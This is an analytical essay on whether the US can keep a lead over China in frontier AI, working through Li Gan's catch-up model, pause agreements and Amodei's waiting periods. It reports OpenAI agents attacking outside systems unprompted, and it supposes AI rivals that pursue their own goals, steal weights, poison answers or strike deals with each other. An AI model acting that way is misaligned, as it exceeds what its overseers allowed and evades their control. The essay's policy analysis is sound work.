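In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) had already disputed that a country can build a durable lead in AI. He regards AI as dual-use software, which spreads so quickly that an advantage disappears within months. As evidence, he cites the performance gap between American and Chinese systems, which fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Abiri was criticizing governments that give up safety rules to gain speed, which Anthropic does not propose, but his argument applies to any policy that depends on a long lead.

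His evidence is weaker than it sounds. A 2% gap on a benchmark can hide a lag of many months. The narrowing also took place while both of the routes Anthropic describes were open, so it shows that capabilities spread when followers can buy access and obtain chips, but not that they would spread as fast otherwise. Anthropic can't show how much of the narrowing came from those routes, so it can't show how much closing them would undo. If the two people who spoke to Reuters are right about engineering and algorithms, ending distillation completely might lengthen the lag only slightly.

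mtslive points out a tension in the American position. The more Chinese developers depend on American models, the harder it should be for them to take the lead, because they would run out of better models to copy. Anthropic nevertheless warns that they might overtake the United States. Both can be true if a follower uses the leader's last released model to do its own research, as in Whitfill's example, and has enough chips to do it quickly. That makes the supply of chips more important than distillation in deciding who is ahead, even if distillation matters more for how far behind the follower is.

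### When the rivals are AI systems

Some of these channels would disappear if the leader and follower were AI systems with their own goals, because such systems would have little reason to publish their discoveries and wouldn't change employers. Theft is harder to predict. Kokotajlo expected less spying once AI systems hold the secrets, while the forum participant who doubted that leads stay constant expected AI to become better at stealing them. Neither gave evidence about whether attack or defence would improve faster.

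Stolen weights would also be less useful to an AI system than to a company, because they contain the leader's goals along with its abilities. An AI follower that used the stolen model for research would depend on a copy of its rival. It would have to retrain the copy or monitor it closely, and human developers can't yet do either reliably with their own models. Distillation, which means training on the leader's answers, would be safer only if the leader didn't notice, because a leader that noticed could deliberately corrupt those answers.

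The rivals could also bargain, as the American and Chinese AIs do in *AI 2027*. A follower that can make such a deal benefits from its position even if it never catches up.

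## What happens when the leader slows down or stops

A follower that copies the leader runs out of new things to copy once the leader stops. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It argues that catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered.

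Both figures are judgments. The lead roughly matches the lags others have measured, but there is no comparable evidence for the year because no leading country has ever halted. The group calls that year "breathing room". The United States could slow down for a while to make AI safer and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it.

### Own research and diffusion

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model around these two figures in November 2026. It separates what the follower discovers from what it learns from the leader. If G is the capability gap, the follower's monthly progress is

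a + δG,

where a is its own research and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. This is Nelson and Phelps's law with research by the follower added.

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed, so dG/dt = −a − δG. Starting from a gap of G₀, the solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ,

which reaches zero after

ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a.

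The number u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

Suppose both parties gain one point a month and the follower is six points, or six months, behind. The follower makes 0.2 points a month itself and gets 0.8 from the leader, so δ is 13.3% a month and u is 4. If the leader keeps going, the follower reaches the leader's present level in six months. If the leader halts, the follower needs ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months, because it gains less from diffusion as the gap closes. Six months after the halt, the gap is down to 1.9 points, but the follower is gaining only 0.45 points a month and needs about six more months to close it.

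If the leader slows to a speed of ν instead of halting, the gap changes at ν − a − δG and settles at

(ν − a) / δ.

A leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research is therefore never overtaken. In the example, a leader at half speed ends up 2.25 points ahead instead of six. If it then halted, the follower would catch up in under seven months. Once the gap has settled, the catch-up time after a halt is ln(ν/a)/δ, so each halving of the leader's speed before the halt shortens that time by 5.2 months.

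### Six months' lead in an 18-month takeoff

Gan applies this to a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. His capability scale runs from 0, where AI automates the engineering work of machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. In this takeoff, computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, and with the same computing power, research is ten times as fast at the end of the scale as at the start. The leader therefore needs 15 months for the first half of the scale and three for the second.

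Gan chose a and δ so that the follower starts six months behind and would take 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. With these choices, δ is 10.6% a month, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

The table uses his parameters to compare two followers while the leader advances rapidly. One retraces the leader's path six months later, as if the two never learned from each other. The other follows Gan's equation. A negative value means the follower has not yet reached the start of the scale.

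| Months into the takeoff | Leader | Follower retracing the leader's path | Follower that also learns from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The retracing follower starts 0.06 behind and ends 0.71 behind. Learning from the leader shortens the lag from six months to about five but reduces the final gap only to 0.65. The learning closes a tenth of the gap each month, which makes little difference when the leader covers half the scale in three months.

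According to Gan, if the leader stopped at any point in the race, the follower would need at least 9.9 months to catch up, compared with 12 at the start. The time the leader could stop before being caught therefore falls slightly, even though the capability gap grows about elevenfold.

### How much rests on the diffusion share

Gan infers the 81% from the AI Futures Project's two figures rather than measuring it. The project based its one-year figure on a judgment that China relies heavily on American work. The model can't confirm that judgment because it is one of the inputs. The result is also sensitive to the length of the lead. In a simpler version with constant speeds, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight.

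If Chinese progress does depend this heavily on American models, slowing those models alone might slow both countries without a treaty, as mtslive speculates.

Gan also ran the model with less diffusion and more research by the follower, keeping the lag at six months. The second column gives the speed of the follower's own research relative to the leader's at the same date and capability.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research | Time to catch a halted leader |
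|---|---|---|
| 81% | 13% | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 27% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 42% | 7.6 months |
| None | 71% | 6.0 months |
| None, with equal computing power | 100% | 4.4 months |

The follower in the last row needs less than six months because it has more computing power today than the leader had when it made the same progress.

The first row requires a very weak follower. Its research speed, 13% of the leader's, is what a follower would reach with 1.7% of the leader's computing power. With a tenth of the leader's computing power, a follower would work at 32% of the leader's speed and catch up in between 7.6 and 9.1 months. With half, the ratio between the two projects in *AI 2027*, it would work at 71% and catch up in six months. The year of breathing room therefore depends at least as much on China having few chips for research as on its reliance on American models.

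The same parameter determines how far the leader can slow down. At full speed, the leader in Gan's model spends half of its computing power on capability research. He finds that it could cut this share to about 0.86% and never be overtaken. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's computing power, the same formula would give a minimum of 5%.

The linear law of diffusion is also doubtful, because it has the follower's monthly gain from diffusion growing elevenfold during the race, from 0.006 to 0.07, and a follower might not be able to absorb that much. If the monthly gain could never exceed its starting level, the follower would finish about 0.9 behind instead of 0.65.

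After a halt, the follower could catch up more slowly or more quickly than the law predicts. If it has already learned whatever leaks easily, the rest would come more slowly and the leader would have more than a year. But the leader's best models would stay on sale, and the follower could spend months distilling them without having to start again on a newer one. Stealing the leader's weights would close most of the gap in a day.

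### A pause gets riskier as it goes on

Gan focuses mainly on an agreement in which both countries pause. If they keep to it, the capability gap stays fixed. But both keep building data centres, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a follower that secretly resumed research would need to catch up. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two.

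In the earlier example, the follower is six points behind and gains 0.2 points a month from its own research. Research capacity doubles every year in Gan's model, so after one year of pausing, the follower's own research would yield 0.4 points a month, and after two years 0.8. Diffusion would be as fast as before. With these values, the formula gives catch-up times of 8.2 and 5.2 months, close to Gan's own results. The follower's own research matters most in the last stretch, when there is little left to copy, and growing computing power shortens that stretch.

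A country that wants to deter cheating then has to detect it faster, which means paying for more monitoring. Gan calculates how long the agreement would remain worth its cost to both sides. In his example, it lasts until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost makes any agreement impossible. These dates depend on how much each country values survival and control, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the numbers he chose for them.

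A leader that loses its lead in this way can regain it. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader does nothing until the pause ends. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader still reaches the end of the scale first, less than four months after restarting. The follower can no longer learn from a leader it has passed, and its own research is slow. In this case, being overtaken matters only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead.

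The stored-up computing power also makes the eventual takeoff faster. With Gan's parameters, a leader that paused for a year at the start of the takeoff would then complete it in about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay the end by only about five months. After a two-year pause, the takeoff would last six and a half months. The AI Futures Project calls such unused computing power "dry tinder", and its plan for an international agreement proposed that each side be able to destroy the other side's unused computing power.

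### Amodei's waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that developers could gain this time without giving up the American lead if they coordinated.

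In November, Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

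The table uses Gan's parameters to estimate roughly how far two or three months would set a leader back at different stages. The first three rows assume that the leader stops all research, which is more than Amodei proposes. The last row assumes that it continues research with a model two or three months old.

| | First two or three months of the takeoff | Last two or three months |
|---|---|---|
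| Progress the leader forgoes by stopping | 0.03 or 0.04 | 0.40 or 0.51 |
| Gap at the end of the stop | 0.04 in both cases | 0.28 or 0.20 |
| Gap on the same date without the stop | 0.07 or 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Research speed with the older model | 94% or 91% of normal | 40% or 31% of normal |

A two-month stop at the end of the takeoff shrinks the leader's capability gap by about 15 times as much as a two-month stop at the start. Either stop shortens the lead by two months, because the follower spends that time catching up.

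The last row is closer to the actual proposal. The wait would slow research more as progress accelerates. Early on, a model two months old is almost as good a researcher as the newest one, so the wait barely slows research. Late in the takeoff, it would more than halve the speed of research, though the slowdown would be somewhat smaller than the table shows, because a leader already slowed by the rule would have a smaller gap between its old and new models.

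The wait also repeats with every new model, so the total delay can exceed a single wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated the rule in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

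A delay of 126 days, or about four months, is still large compared with the American lead. If China retraced the American path without learning from it, the delay would cut a six-month lead to about two months and an eight-month lead to four, and would eliminate a four-month lead. A follower that depends on American models would gain less, because the rule would also delay the models it copies.

A leader that waits before using its new models still does its research with better AI than the follower has, as long as the wait is shorter than its lead. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. With a lead of four to eight months, American researchers would be using weaker AI than their Chinese rivals under this rule, unless China adopted it too.

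Anthropic can delay for far less time than the United States as a whole without losing its lead. Its closest competitors are American companies with similar computing power, and OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's general capability within weeks. In Gan's model, a rival that has equal computing power and is one month behind catches up in just under a month if the leader stops. A company that delays for six weeks on its own could therefore lose its lead, which helps to explain why Amodei wants the law to apply to every frontier developer and why Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one he recommends.

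### The case against spending the lead

Leavy (2026) rejected Amodei's September plan outright in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. A leader that slows down alone gives up some of its lead. How much it can safely give up depends on the catch-up time, the least certain number in the calculation.

The AI Futures Project's plan relies on the United States speeding up again in time, but a leader could find it hard to notice that it had overestimated how long its lead would last. In the first months after a halt, a follower that depends on diffusion may look much like one that does strong research of its own, since both close the gap quickly. Later, only the follower that depends on diffusion slows down. A leader that planned on having 12 months might not discover that it had seven or eight until most of them had passed. The follower's unreleased models would make the difference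 even harder to see.

Sources also disagree about when the leader should slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late in the takeoff, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI is capable enough to help with safety research. It acknowledges that slowing down early might leave less of a lead for that stage. In Gan's simulations, spreading the delay over the whole takeoff works better if the follower keeps racing. With both countries at full speed, the chance of catastrophe in his scenario is 80%. Capping the leader's monthly risk raises it to 97%, and requiring research to use older models raises it to 87%, because both policies slow the leader late and let a less careful follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Spreading the delay, with 5% of computing power for capability research and 25% for safety, lowers it to 41%.

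Those percentages are based on the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of 75% for a single country's takeoff, so little besides their order is informative. The order also depends on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone when the first country finishes its takeoff. If the follower's takeoff continues until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in the race and at least 86% under each of these rules. In that case, slowing the leader reduces the risk only a little unless the follower also becomes more careful.

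Slowing down delays the benefits of AI even when there is no rival. IFP, an American think tank, warned in August 2026 against taking a decision to slow AI lightly, because more advanced AI could bring new medicines and faster economic growth. It recommends preparing to slow only the most dangerous kinds of automated research, and extending the American lead first so that there is more time available for a slowdown.

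In Gan's model, the catch-up time is hard to extend. If the follower lags by six months and would take 12 months to catch up, cutting either its own research or the rate of diffusion by 10% adds only about 0.6 months. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion raises it to 14.9. These are all far short of the two years at the upper end of Amodei's hopes, which would require the follower to slow down as well.

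According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei responds to worries about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with him on this, though he thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

The AI Futures Project adds that a leader afraid of losing its lead by slowing down may not really have one. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined state, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could get it almost immediately afterwards. Slowing down while improving security might then produce a larger lead at the capabilities that matter most. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says that its own delay let it move staff to security work, and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems,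 but it's unclear from that number whether a foreign intelligence service could still get in.
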